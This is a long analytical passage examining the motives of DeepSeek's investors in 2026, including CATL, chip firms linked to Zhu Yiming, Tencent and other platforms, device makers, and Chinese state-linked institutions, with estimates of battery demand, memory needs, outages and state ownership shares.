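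CATL held its next call on 20 October, two days before Bloomberg reported that the second round was complete. Its *2026年10月20日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026) covers eight questions, on subjects from battery swapping to the factory in Hungary, and mentions neither data centres nor DeepSeek.

CATL's other deals are more informative. In mid-August it agreed to take 49% of the parent company of Zhongheng Electric, which has long made direct-current power systems for data centres and sells them to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Caixin's *CATL Buys Into AI Data-Center Supply Chain* (2026) called this its third major investment in AI infrastructure in five months, after DeepSeek and the data-centre operator VNET. The price was 4.1 billion yuan. 东方财富网's *中恒电气：控股股东获宁德时代41亿元增资* (2026) reports that 3.5 billion of this is in cash and the rest in shares. Zhu Guoding keeps control of Zhongheng. The companies also signed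 a cooperation agreement on the same day, and 第一财经's *中恒电气：控股股东获宁德时代增资41亿元* (2026) lists a CATL subsidiary, Shidai Tianyuan, among the signatories.

Zhongheng had about 31% of the Chinese market for direct-current supply in AI data centres in 2025, the largest share of any company, according to 字母榜. Its 800-volt products were still being prepared for commercial production in August.

The VNET deal was larger and less direct. *VNET Announces New Strategic Investors* (2026) describes the buyers as two companies under a partnership whose general partner is a CATL affiliate that CATL neither controls nor consolidates in its accounts. They bought up to 38.1% of VNET from an existing shareholder for about $942 million, or 6.4 billion yuan, so none of the money went to VNET. For a set period, they must vote some of their shares as VNET's founder, Josh Chen, instructs. The sale closed on 21 September,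 according to 每经网's *世纪互联宣布宁德时代关联方战略投资完成交割* (2026). Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies, described the deal as a large strategic foothold for CATL, with Chen still in charge.

A month before the sale closed, VNET and CATL signed a cooperation agreement. *VNET Announces Strategic Cooperation with CATL* (2026) mentions gigawatt-scale sites that combine computing with energy supply, and direct connections to green power. The companies still have to negotiate contracts for individual projects.

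| Company | What it does | Paid from CATL's side (billion yuan) | Stake | Who controls the company | Published cooperation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongheng's parent | Power supply for data centres | 4.1 | 49% | Zhu Guoding | Yes |
| VNET | Runs data centres | 6.4 | 38.1% | Josh Chen | Yes, with project contracts still to come |
| DeepSeek, both rounds | AI models | about 15 | about 2.8% | Liang Wenfeng | None known |

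The three investments look like parts of one plan. Li (2026), in *CATL redraws AI ambitions with DeepSeek, VNET and an energy-first strategy*, describes CATL as taking a position at the "energy layer" of AI computing. CATL has invested in its customers before. 刘诗雨 (2026), in *宁王的资本局，神似英伟达*, lists its stakes in carmakers including Avatr, Zeekr and Chery, and argues that these stakes brought CATL into the design of new cars earlier, made carmakers more likely to choose its batteries and made switching suppliers more expensive.

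DeepSeek, however, differs from the other two companies in the table. It received more money than the other two combined, although its business is the least connected to battery sales, and it is the only one without a published cooperation agreement. CATL may have invested partly for the financial return. It has more than 150 direct investments, including one in a nuclear-fusion start-up that will not order batteries in quantity for a long time. In the first half of 2026, its investment income was 6.15 billion yuan, about 11% of its profit before tax.

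### How many batteries DeepSeek could buy

财新网's *宁德时代拓展新业务 5个月内入股三家AIDC相关公司* (2026) describes CATL's purchases as an investment made before the market takes off, and warns that data centres' demand for storage is fairly limited in the short term. A rough calculation shows how small DeepSeek's share of that demand could be.

If DeepSeek spent the whole 105.5 billion yuan on Nvidia servers, CATL would earn about 33 million yuan from supplying the site's batteries, compared with the 10 billion it invested. At October's price of 19 million yuan each, DeepSeek would get about 5,550 servers. At roughly 15 kilowatts per server, they would draw 83 megawatts, or about 100 with cooling. Four hours of storage for a site of that size is 0.4 gigawatt-hours. CATL sold more than 260 gigawatt-hours of batteries in the third quarter, so it sells that much in three and a half hours. The profit figure uses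 字母榜's estimate that CATL makes a net profit of about 82 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Cheaper, less efficient Chinese chips would mean a bigger site for the same money, and complete storage systems may earn more than the average battery, but neither could bring the profit anywhere near 10 billion yuan.

Because CATL still owns the shares, battery sales do not have to cover the full price of the stake. They have to provide only the extra value that the stake has for CATL compared with a fund. For the October stake to be worth even a tenth more, CATL would need an extra billion yuan of profit. That means about 12 gigawatt-hours of battery sales that it would otherwise have missed, enough to give 3 gigawatts of data centres four hours of storage. VNET's entire wholesale business had 1 gigawatt in operation at the end of June.

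CATL's defenders can fairly reply that it is investing for the longer term. 刘诗雨 cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the world's data centres will need 268 gigawatts more than the grids can supply by 2030, with the gap widening after 2028. Covering that whole shortfall for four hours would take about 1,070 gigawatt-hours of storage, roughly the battery capacity CATL now sells in a year. CATL has also had a small business grow into a large one before. Its energy storage revenue rose from 189 million yuan in 2018 to 62.4 billion in 2025.

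CATL will also need new customers. In July it had 764 gigawatt-hours of capacity under construction, most of it due to start production within two years. If that is an annual figure, it would raise the company's output by about 70%. The timing fits the investment reasonably well, since investors in the second round probably cannot sell before autumn 2029.

This reply depends on the claim that DeepSeek will influence what other companies buy, which is hard to believe for batteries. A model runs equally well whoever made the batteries, so an operator that adopts DeepSeek's models has no reason to copy its power supply. The claim is more plausible for chips, because software has to suit the processor it runs on, and a developer as widely used as DeepSeek can make one kind of processor much more attractive than another.

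### Why large models need so much memory

The DRAM in an AI server first has to hold the model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and at one byte each they fill 671 gigabytes. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it takes nine of them just to hold the model.

Each conversation needs memory as well. The model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. For each token, V3 stores 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers, about 70 kilobytes in total. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up 7 gigabytes. With 95 such conversations open at once, the stored results need as much memory as the model itself. Memory demand therefore grows with the number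 of users and the length of their conversations, even if the models stay the same size.

DeepSeek is unusually good at saving memory, which makes it a less certain source of demand for memory chips. It reached the 70 kilobytes with a compression method it developed, while comparable models of V3's generation needed several times as much. Each such improvement means fewer memory chips per conversation, but it also makes conversations cheaper, so people may have more of them. A memory maker cannot know in advance which effect will be larger.

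The three chip companies connected with the round would benefit in different ways. CXMT gains directly when someone buys servers that contain its DRAM. GigaDevice designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, mainly small-capacity DRAM, simple control processors and the flash memory that stores start-up software in many devices. Few of these are used as working memory in AI servers, but GigaDevice gains when a shortage raises memory prices generally. SMIC, a foundry, would gain indirectly, because DeepSeek would not normally order from it but might well buy processors from a company that does.

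### Zhu Yiming's stake as insurance

21世纪商业评论 interprets Zhu Yiming's investment as insurance for the next ten years of demand for CXMT's and GigaDevice's chips. Zhu had previously invested mostly in companies that supply chip factories with equipment and materials, whereas DeepSeek is a user of chips.

Zhu has good reason to worry about demand, because memory companies' profits swing widely. GigaDevice earned 160 million yuan in 2023, more than 90% less than the year before, and then 11.07 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. Zhu has also tried hard to become less exposed to these swings. In 2016, 32 days after GigaDevice listed, it suspended trading in its shares to plan a 6.5 billion yuan takeover that would have brought it into DRAM. The deal fell through, and Zhu went to Hefei and started what became CXMT.

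Still, "insurance" is a strange word for a stake in DeepSeek, because insurance pays out when things go badly and the stake would probably lose value at the same time as Zhu's chip companies. If spending on AI collapsed, memory prices and DeepSeek's shares would both fall, and the stake would add to the losses.

GigaDevice's stake in DeepSeek gives it some protection against a memory glut. If memory makers build too many factories and prices fall while demand for AI stays strong, CXMT earns less, but DeepSeek pays less for its servers. The stake might also help if demand held up but orders went to CXMT's larger foreign rivals, provided that DeepSeek preferred a supplier connected to one of its shareholders. The protection is modest in any case, because GigaDevice's investment of 1.5 billion yuan is about 8% of its cash and 14% of its profit for the nine months.

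投中网 also suggests that Zhu can offer DeepSeek memory chips suited to its needs and a secure domestic supply. This is plausible, but it makes the investment harder to explain as a way of winning orders, because in a worldwide shortage a memory maker can easily sell its chips and it is the buyers who struggle to secure supply. If CXMT's people invested to win orders, they would have to be thinking of the years after the shortage, as CATL must be thinking of the years after 2028.

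CXMT's own funds support its suppliers, so a stake in a customer is also unusual for it. GigaDevice owns no factories and has less to protect, so according to 21世纪商业评论 it invests more widely in search of new business and mostly lets Shixi Capital choose the projects. The DeepSeek investment looks much more typical of GigaDevice than of CXMT.

Shixi's record suggests a simpler motive, which is financial return. In 2020 it paid 30 million yuan for shares in Huahai Qingke, which makes polishing machines that DRAM factories need. The company listed in 2022, and Shixi sold in 2023, once the rules allowed it, possibly for more than ten times what it had paid. It also invested in the image-sensor designer SmartSens and the chip-testing company Semitronix, both of which listed within two years. 投中网 insists that the DeepSeek stake is an industrial judgement about the next cycle and not a financial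 investment, but Shixi's investments could usually be both.

High-Flyer has also invested in the chip company CXMT. When CXMT listed in July 2026, 194 of High-Flyer's investment products bought shares in the offering for about 175 million yuan, the largest allocation to any private fund manager. By the end of the first day they had a paper profit of more than 800 million yuan, meaning the shares had risen more than fivefold. 21世纪商业评论 groups this with other mutual investments in Zhu's circle. For example, two companies controlled by the investment firm Yunfeng each put $25 million into GigaDevice's Hong Kong share sale, and GigaDevice later put $100 million into a Yunfeng fund.

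The pattern suggests that Liang and Zhu had some reason to view each other favourably, but not much more. Chinese quantitative funds routinely apply for shares in new listings, and High-Flyer would have wanted these shares whether or not Zhu was interested in DeepSeek. The purchase is also only a twentieth of what Shixi invested in the round.

The evidence is weakest for Juyuan, the investment firm linked to SMIC. If DeepSeek adapts its models to Chinese processors, the designers of those processors will sell more of them and need SMIC to make more, particularly while export controls keep the designers out of the most advanced foreign factories. DeepSeek's influence on other buyers could therefore matter more to SMIC than to any other supplier in the round. But SMIC's share of Juyuan's stake is unknown, and the fund's other backers may have no interest in whether SMIC gets more orders.

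### What a shareholding adds to a sale

No company in this group has announced a supply contract with DeepSeek. When a stake is an ordinary part of a supply deal, the contract often follows later. But suppliers that invest money in exchange for orders tend to put the orders in writing, so the lack of an announced contract is some evidence against this view.

刘诗雨 uses Nvidia as a comparison. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that not investing early in the AI company Anthropic was a mistake. Google and Amazon provided the billions of dollars Anthropic needed, and Anthropic became a large user of their chips. Nvidia and Microsoft later invested $15 billion, and Anthropic committed to using computing power based on Nvidia's newest chips. This is the best evidence that a supplier can buy demand, though the commitment in the later deal was public.

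CATL has made bargains of this kind itself. When lithium was expensive in 2023, it offered to price some of the batteries it sold to selected carmakers as if lithium cost 200,000 yuan a tonne, about half the market price. In return, the carmakers would give CATL about 80% of their battery orders for three years. CATL could seek these orders by offering a discount under contract, without needing shares in the carmakers.

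Anthropic also differed from DeepSeek in that it needed the money, so its investors could ask for something in return. DeepSeek had more offers than it could accept and did not have to bargain. CATL's money did not make DeepSeek's data centres any bigger, because another investor would have gladly taken its place. CATL could hope only for a better chance of supplying the data centres.

DeepSeek raised the subject of cooperation when it asked for written offers of data and business, and a supplier might reasonably have taken this as a sign that DeepSeek would listen to its shareholders. But DeepSeek was asking what investors could do for it, and an investor that promises cheap batteries or guaranteed memory chips has made a concession in order to invest.

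A shareholder might also learn things that help it design better products. 刘诗雨 argues this about CATL's newer investments, because each use of batteries has its own power needs and safety standards, and a company that sees them early can shape the next generation of equipment. Whether DeepSeek's investors learn anything similar depends on private conversations between the companies. The investors have no votes and therefore no formal say in what DeepSeek builds, and they saw few documents even before they invested.

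VNET and Zhongheng offer CATL much better access to the same knowledge. VNET plans and runs data centres for many customers, so CATL can discuss storage while a site is still being planned. Zhongheng already sells to the large internet companies, although 字母榜 cautions that it is not yet clear whether those customers will also buy CATL's batteries. If CATL wanted only to sell to data centres, it would have little need for a stake in DeepSeek on top of these two.

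Even where CATL owns part of a customer, the shares explain only some of its success. Its battery factories ran at about 95% of capacity in the first half of 2026, even though carmakers were openly looking for other suppliers. 刘诗雨 attributes the high rate to cost, performance, production quality and reliable delivery. DeepSeek could choose CATL for the same reasons even if CATL were not a shareholder.

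CATL invested twice as much in October as in June, at a price 42% higher. By then it had had four months to find out whether being a shareholder helped it win business. However, IDG, a venture capital firm with no batteries or chips to sell, also invested slightly more the second time.

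## The view that platforms and device makers are securing a model

Five internet platforms and four manufacturers paid about 27.9 billion yuan in the second round, for 27% of Chengyan. CATL would like to sell equipment to DeepSeek, but most of these nine companies would be DeepSeek's customers. They run apps or sell devices that millions of people use, and these products increasingly need a language model. The companies may have invested to make sure they get a good one.

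Training a leading model costs billions of yuan a year, and a company that spends that much can still fall behind. Using somebody else's model is much cheaper, but several of the best Chinese models belong to companies that compete with the likely buyers. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, competes with Meituan in food delivery and with Ctrip in travel. ByteDance, which develops Doubao, competes with Tencent and Xiaohongshu for users and advertisers. App owners can be wary of another company's AI. In October, 第一财经 reported that 151 apps were refusing to connect to Doubao's phone assistant.

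DeepSeek is a safer supplier for these companies because it doesn't compete with them in food delivery or phones. As shareholders, they might also hope for better treatment than other customers when capacity runs short or a new model comes out.

### Tencent's need for DeepSeek

Tencent has invested 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, and its reasons are the best documented. In June, 象先志 described Tencent's Hunyuan models as mediocre and behind both Doubao and DeepSeek. Tencent had about a billion users on its messaging apps, WeChat and QQ, and most needed a model strong enough to offer them. On this account, bringing in the best available model made more sense than waiting for Hunyuan to catch up.

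Tencent began using DeepSeek's models more than 15 months before it first bought shares in the company. Yicai Global reported on a trial of DeepSeek in WeChat search on 17 February 2025, and Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, added DeepSeek's R1 model the same month. The column instead dates DeepSeek's arrival in both products to early 2026.

Tencent's largest use of outside models is now WorkBuddy, an office assistant that it launched in March 2026. WorkBuddy chooses between several models according to the task. *WorkBuddy存在感极强* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentator's notes on Tencent's August earnings call, reports that management's first priority for capital spending was training better Hunyuan models, and its second was the compute to run Hunyuan, DeepSeek and other models for WorkBuddy. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that Hunyuan could become WorkBuddy's main model if it handled enough problems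 cheaply, but would not be the only one.

By the next call, on 18 November, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that Lau called WorkBuddy the largest customer of almost every Chinese open-weight model. Tencent therefore has a large and continuing use for DeepSeek's models or others as good.

### Tencent's own models

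Hunyuan improved quickly while the second round was under way. Tencent released the full version of Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that, at its release, Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which compares how well models carry out tasks, and that Tencent already uses it in WorkBuddy and Yuanbao. The idea that Tencent has no leading model was plausible when the company first invested, but it was weaker by October and has been hard to defend since Hy4's release.

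WeChat is Tencent's most valuable product, and its new assistant, Xiaowei, runs on Tencent's own WeLM rather than on DeepSeek. WeLM is a small model designed to protect privacy, handle tasks inside WeChat and keep running costs low. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users by November. In August, 时代财经 reported that WeChat's AI team was hiring for every stage of model development, from data preparation to evaluation. Tencent is evidently unwilling to depend on an outside supplier where a failure would hurt it most. Its Yuanbao chatbot, which adopted DeepSeek early, now matters less to the company. Lau admitted that Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent expected and said the company had cut spending on it sharply.

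The amounts also suggest that DeepSeek is Tencent's second option. Tencent's new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, 10.5 billion in the second and 15.2 billion in the third. The total is 34.5 billion, compared with 20 billion for the DeepSeek shares, which Tencent can eventually sell. Tencent also routinely buys stakes in other companies. At the end of September it held listed shares worth 505.4 billion yuan and unlisted ones with a book value of 397.2 billion, so DeepSeek accounts for only about 2% of the total.

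A second option could still be useful to Tencent. 降噪NoNoise (2026) argues in *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* that Alibaba and ByteDance have each built a full range of AI businesses, while Tencent's range is incomplete. China Money Network, drawing on a Reuters report from June, suggests that closer ties with DeepSeek could help Tencent keep up with domestic rivals.

Since the round closed, Tencent has gained another reason to want other suppliers. On 16 November the United States began to require licences for foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Lau said the rule would affect training and might delay the next Hunyuan version. But he expected it to set back everyone in China, which would include DeepSeek.

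DeepSeek supplies Tencent but may also compete with it. Its chatbot had about 129 million monthly users in June, third among China's AI apps, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage, One of Its Worst This Year* (2026). An analyst on the August call asked how WorkBuddy would compete once model developers offered their own software for carrying out tasks, and Lau gave no direct answer. DeepSeek released a new architecture for such software around the start of November. Tencent may therefore want a stake in a possible competitor as much as it wants a secure supplier.

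### The other four platforms

Meituan, the food-delivery company, could use a model to take orders in conversation, handle complaints or help restaurants write menus, but it already has its own. In September 2025 it published LongCat-Flash, an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters, and launched an ordering assistant based on LongCat.

Meituan is probably more threatened by other companies' assistants. When someone asks a chatbot to order dinner, the chatbot's owner can decide which delivery service gets the order and charge for it. Tencent is considering this for WeChat. Lau spoke of charging merchants and service providers a fee when Xiaowei deals with their software agents. 卫夕指北 gives an order placed through Meituan as an example. Meituan may have invested to get its restaurants into DeepSeek's chatbot, rather than to get DeepSeek's model into its own app.

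Ctrip faces the same risk with flights and hotels. It introduced a travel model called Wendao in 2023, but planning a trip takes general reasoning as well as travel data. For example, a family might change its dates, add a grandparent who can't climb stairs and then ask for a cheaper hotel. Ctrip therefore probably has more use for an outside model than Meituan does.

NetEase makes games and has an education business, Youdao. It could use a language model to let game characters answer players freely or to explain mistakes to students. Youdao has trained its own education model, Ziyue, and early in 2025 it announced that it would also use DeepSeek-R1. At about the same time, NetEase announced a character connected to DeepSeek in its game Justice Mobile. NetEase invested through a subsidiary that shares its name with Leihuo, the studio that makes the game. That fits an interest in using DeepSeek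 for games, although NetEase may have chosen the subsidiary because it was a convenient company to hold the shares.

Xiaohongshu's users post reviews, travel tips and advice, and a model could use millions of these posts to answer questions. The company published its own model, dots.llm1, in June 2025, with 142 billion parameters. It is much smaller than DeepSeek's V3, so Xiaohongshu might well prefer a stronger model for difficult questions.

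### Phones, appliances and cars

vivo controls what its customers see when they switch on their phones, so it can choose which model answers them. It has developed its own BlueLM models since 2023, and in February 2025 it announced that its phone assistant would also use DeepSeek-R1.

A phone maker needs models of very different sizes. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. V3, at 671 gigabytes, has to run in a data centre. vivo can handle simple or private requests on the phone and send harder ones to a large model. A good outside supplier of large models is therefore useful even to a company that trains its own small ones.

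Midea has less need for a leading model in its appliances. A small model can handle a request to make the bedroom cooler, and few people want long conversations with their appliances. Midea still announced an air conditioner with DeepSeek in early 2025. It also owns the German robot maker Kuka, so it may be more interested in what models could eventually do in factories.

Geely announced in February 2025 that it had combined DeepSeek-R1 with its own Xingrui model for cars. It used distillation, training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, to improve how the car responds to drivers. In the same month it published two models with StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer. Geely had another AI partner, which may be one reason it invested only 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

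Luxshare does not fit this explanation because it mainly manufactures products for other companies. For example, it assembles iPhones and AirPods for Apple, but Apple decides which AI model they use. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Owning part of DeepSeek gives Luxshare no say in that choice. Luxshare also makes cables and connectors for data centres, and it could hope to build a device for DeepSeek one day, so its motive is probably closer to CATL's.

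The integrations dated above are from early 2025, more than a year before any of these companies could buy shares. In a November 2026 article on the 31 investors, 刘晓洁 of 第一财经 describes in general terms what each group could bring to DeepSeek. Platforms have places where people talk, read and shop, and device makers control what users see first. The article mentions no DeepSeek integration for Meituan, Ctrip, Xiaohongshu or Luxshare, and no newer one for the others.

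### Running DeepSeek's models without a stake

Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, any of these companies can build them into its products without owning shares. A company without enough servers can rent the models from another provider. Yicai Global reported that Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had put them on their cloud platforms by 5 February 2025. In October 2026 DeepSeek also published software for running models efficiently, which makes it easier to do without DeepSeek's own service.

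vivo, Midea and Meituan each invested about 3 billion yuan. At October's prices, that would have bought nearly 160 Nvidia servers. Each has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, more than three times what V3's parameters take up. Servers wear out while shares may rise in value, so the two purchases are not equivalent. But if vivo's only concern was having a model available, the servers would have given it much more certainty.

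The investment makes sense as a way of securing a model only if shareholders get something that other users cannot get as easily.

### Guaranteed capacity

Investing may give platforms and device makers priority when DeepSeek's service is overloaded. Many companies use the models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to DeepSeek's servers. If the API fails, every product that relies on it may fail too.

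DeepSeek's services failed twice in the first week of November. On 3 November the chat service and the APIs for its two main models, V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, partly broke down at 16:58. They were working again about an hour later, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek服务已恢复，今年以来至少已有10次大范围故障* (2026). All three broke down again at 15:11 on 7 November, and 钛媒体's *DeepSeek再次出现网页/API部分中断* reported at 15:40 that DeepSeek had put a fix in place. A slowdown on 25 November affected only the V4 Pro API and lasted three minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

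October had been worse, with eight failures from 2 October to 3 November, according to 中国新闻周刊's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026). The longest, on 15 October, lasted nearly five hours and took up most of a working morning. From August to October the V4.1 Flash API was available 99.46% of the time, which amounts to about 12 hours of lost service over the three months, or 47 hours a year by the magazine's calculation.

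Rising demand is one likely reason. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 to 25 October, compared with 7.22 trillion for its predecessor in a week at the end of July. If demand keeps growing faster than DeepSeek can add servers, a guaranteed share of its capacity could be very valuable.

But priority helps only while some of the service is still working. On 3 and 7 November the chat service and both main APIs had problems at the same time. A customer can also negotiate guaranteed capacity in an ordinary contract. After the October failures, DeepSeek credited API users for everything they spent from 8 to 14 October, whether or not they were investors.

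Tencent has even less reason to buy shares for this purpose, because it supplies its own computing power for DeepSeek's models. On the November call, its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said that models could now run very effectively on surprisingly few Chinese-made chips. Smaller companies can reduce the risk by switching to a cloud provider when DeepSeek's servers fail.

The money from the round should help DeepSeek expand its capacity, but that benefits every customer. Other investors would also have put in the money if either vivo or CATL had not.

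### Early access and help with tuning

Shareholders might also get new models before other users. A phone maker could then prepare its software and offer the model on the day of its release. The advantage would be brief, because competitors can start the same work once DeepSeek publishes the weights. A lead of a few weeks also matters little when Tencent releases a major new version about every two months. Early access would matter most to vivo, which might want a new feature ready for a phone launch.

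Help from DeepSeek's engineers could be worth more. Fitting a capable model into a car or phone means deciding what it can lose without making mistakes that users notice, and the people who trained the original model know it best. But Geely used R1 for its car model without owning any of DeepSeek, and R1's licence expressly allows distillation. A device maker that wants DeepSeek's engineers to do the work could pay for their time. Owning shares would help only if DeepSeek had too few engineers to help every customer and gave its investors preference.

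### If DeepSeek stops publishing its models

The open-weight objection is weaker for future models, because DeepSeek can stop publishing weights even though it cannot take back those already downloaded. After a stock-market listing, it might want more revenue and keep its best model for paying customers. The older versions would still work but could fall behind within months.

Investors couldn't stop DeepSeek from closing its models or raising its prices, since they have no votes, but their shares would give them some financial protection. If DeepSeek closed its models, raised all its prices by half and kept its customers, it would take in about $250 million more a year, based on the annualised revenue of nearly $500 million that Yang and colleagues reported. Midea owns 0.5% of DeepSeek, so its part of the increase would be about $1.25 million. If Midea had been paying DeepSeek $2.5 million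 a year for its models, its bill would rise by the same amount. The value of Midea's shares would probably rise by much more, because buyers would expect the higher revenue to continue.

This is a good reason for a heavy user of DeepSeek to own some shares, although owning them does not guarantee access to the model. Users also need this protection less while other companies publish strong models. Hy4 is open-weight and ranked first among open models worldwide on Agent Arena when it came out. A company could move to Hy4 if DeepSeek became too expensive, and Tencent has built WorkBuddy so that it can switch between models.

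### Promises of cooperation

An investor without a vote may still gain from closer contact with DeepSeek. The investor's managers might find it easier to arrange meetings with the company, or might hear about a plan in time to suggest a joint product. Such contacts are hard to value from outside, but they could matter to companies that want DeepSeek's chatbot to direct customers to them.

The most direct evidence of such plans comes from 杨 in the STAR Market Daily. The article reports that most industrial investors cared more about possible cooperation in technology and business than purely financial investors did. People familiar with the matter also said that some of the internet platforms in the round would later work with DeepSeek. The article does not name the platforms or mention a contract, product or date.

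Cooperation might also benefit DeepSeek more than the platforms. Ctrip or Xiaohongshu could give it the kind of data it had asked investors for, and a way to turn a conversation into a booking. In return, the platforms might gain customers from among DeepSeek's 129 million users, which would be a better reason for Meituan to invest than access to a model it can already download.

DeepSeek refused nearly every request for special terms in the round, so the share purchase is unlikely to include a promise of capacity or early access. Any such promise to a platform is probably in a separate commercial agreement, which DeepSeek could also offer to a company that owns no shares.

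## The view that state capital is building a domestic supply chain

State investors supplied a reported 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. Some commentators attribute the increase to a national plan to tie a leading model developer to Chinese chips, networks and power, whether or not vivo gets a better phone assistant or CATL sells more batteries.

The argument begins with American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3, to comply with those rules, but Washington restricted it too in October 2023. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. It has also loosened the rules at times, as in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. Chinese companies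 therefore cannot be sure which chips they will be able to buy in two years.

China can replace American chips only if several industries improve together. A new processor needs software and models written for it, but few developers will write for a processor that hardly anyone uses, so chip makers and model developers tend to wait for each other. An investor in both has a reason to coordinate their work, and the Chinese state is the obvious candidate.

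Dao Insights' *DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round as investors back China’s AI champion* linked the first round's investors to Beijing's push for a self-sufficient AI industry. CnTechPost's *China's chip fund in talks to lead DeepSeek funding* (2026) argued that money from the state's chip fund would help Chinese models, software and chips develop together. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* listed advantages that state investors may bring and a venture fund cannot: customers close to the state, regulatory protection and a signal that DeepSeek is strategically important.

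### Official policy in 2025 and 2026

Chinese policy documents describe much the same aim. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build AI hardware and software that work together and are under its own control. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. The opinions set targets of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They also call for better AI chips and supporting software, closer coordination of computing power, and more "patient capital", meaning funding from investors who can wait years for a return.

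The Communist Party then released its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan in October 2025. They call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other fields. The national legislature approved the plan in March 2026.

DeepSeek began its first outside fundraising only in April 2026, so none of these documents could have been written with the round in mind. They set a general direction, and each state company decides what to buy.

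Other rules made such purchases easier. In January 2025 the State Council's general office told officials to judge government investment funds on their overall results, not on single losses. In April the financial regulator raised the share of assets that many insurers may hold in equities. A manager at a state company who wanted to invest in DeepSeek could cite national policy and had less to fear if the investment failed. Policies like these could produce a large state share even if nobody in Beijing chose the investors.

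### Rebuilding the 27%

The 27% figure comes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which is based on details of the round that the publication obtained. The earlier estimates for Chengyan's partners are about 8 billion yuan each for China Mobile and CITIC Securities, 5 billion for China Life, 3 billion for China Telecom and 2 billion for the two CICC entities together. Adding the state AI fund's reported 1 billion brings the total to 27 billion yuan, or 25.6% of the round, which is close to The Information's figure.

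Adding Juyuan, the investment firm linked to SMIC, raises the share to 27.2%. The Information may have counted Juyuan, since 智东西, summarising its article, calls SMIC a state-owned foundry and lists it among the investors. Alternatively, 27 billion yuan is 27% of 100 billion, the lower end of the 100 to 105.5 billion range that 东方财富网 gives for the size of the round.

The table shows how much the result depends on who counts as a state investor. Each row adds to the one above it. The amounts are calculated from the registered percentages and Tencent's reported payment, except for the state AI fund's, which comes from press reports.

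| Investors counted as state | Billion yuan | % of the second round |
|---|---|---|
| State AI fund | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Plus China Mobile and China Telecom | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Plus CITIC Securities, China Life and CICC | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Plus Juyuan | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Plus Shixi | 32.2 | 30.5 |

The case for including Shixi is weak. It holds only if the fund's money came from CXMT and CXMT counts as a state company. CXMT has strong state support. *合肥市产业投资控股（集团）有限公司信用评级报告* (2026), a credit rating report on an investment company owned by the city of Hefei, describes a large injection of money into the CXMT project in 2024. But the Hefei company no longer includes CXMT's parent in its consolidated accounts.

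Whether CITIC Securities counts as state capital is also debatable, because its largest shareholder, the state conglomerate CITIC, owns only about a fifth of it. Requiring majority state ownership would exclude the broker and reduce the 25.6% to about 18%.

The 2% for the first round also depends on what is counted. It is the state AI fund's 1 billion as a share of the full 51 billion, which includes the 20 billion that Liang reportedly invested. Excluding Liang's money, the state's share in June was about 3%. The 2% also leaves out small indirect stakes held by state institutions. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and other large banks had invested indirectly through the National Green Development Fund. These adjustments narrow the gap between the rounds slightly, but the state's share still rose sharply.

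Nearly all of the increase came from five institutions: the two telecom operators, CITIC Securities, CICC and China Life. The two securities firms and the insurer, whose business includes investing, put in 15 billion of the 27 billion. CITIC Securities is also reported to be preparing DeepSeek's listing. The state investors directly involved in the compute supply chain are the telecom operators and, if it counts, Juyuan. Together they supplied less than 13 billion, or about 12% of the round.

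### The state AI fund

The state AI fund was created to invest in this industry, so its actions should reveal more about government intentions than a broker's do. Çelebi (2026), in *DeepSeek seeks record $7.3 billion AI funding round*, describes it as an $8.8 billion fund (about 60 billion yuan at the article's exchange rate) set up in early 2025. In May, the fund was reportedly negotiating to lead the first round. CnTechPost and The Next Web instead named the chip fund, or Big Fund, as the likely leader. The reports may have been describing the same money, because the Big Fund's third phase is a founding investor in the AI fund.

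In the end the AI fund put in about 1 billion of the 51 billion, far less than a lead investor would. It invested the same amount in October's round, which was twice as large, so its share of the money raised fell from 2% to 0.9%. The two purchases used about 3% of the fund's capital, so it could have bought a large holding in DeepSeek if Beijing had wanted one. Liang, the founder, may have refused to sell it more, but in that case he was deciding how much the state could own.

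The fund got better terms than anyone else because it holds its shares directly, outside the partnerships that Liang controls. It can vote its roughly 0.4% of DeepSeek, but that is too small a stake to block anything. Changing the articles of a Chinese limited company takes two thirds of the votes, so blocking a change takes more than a third.

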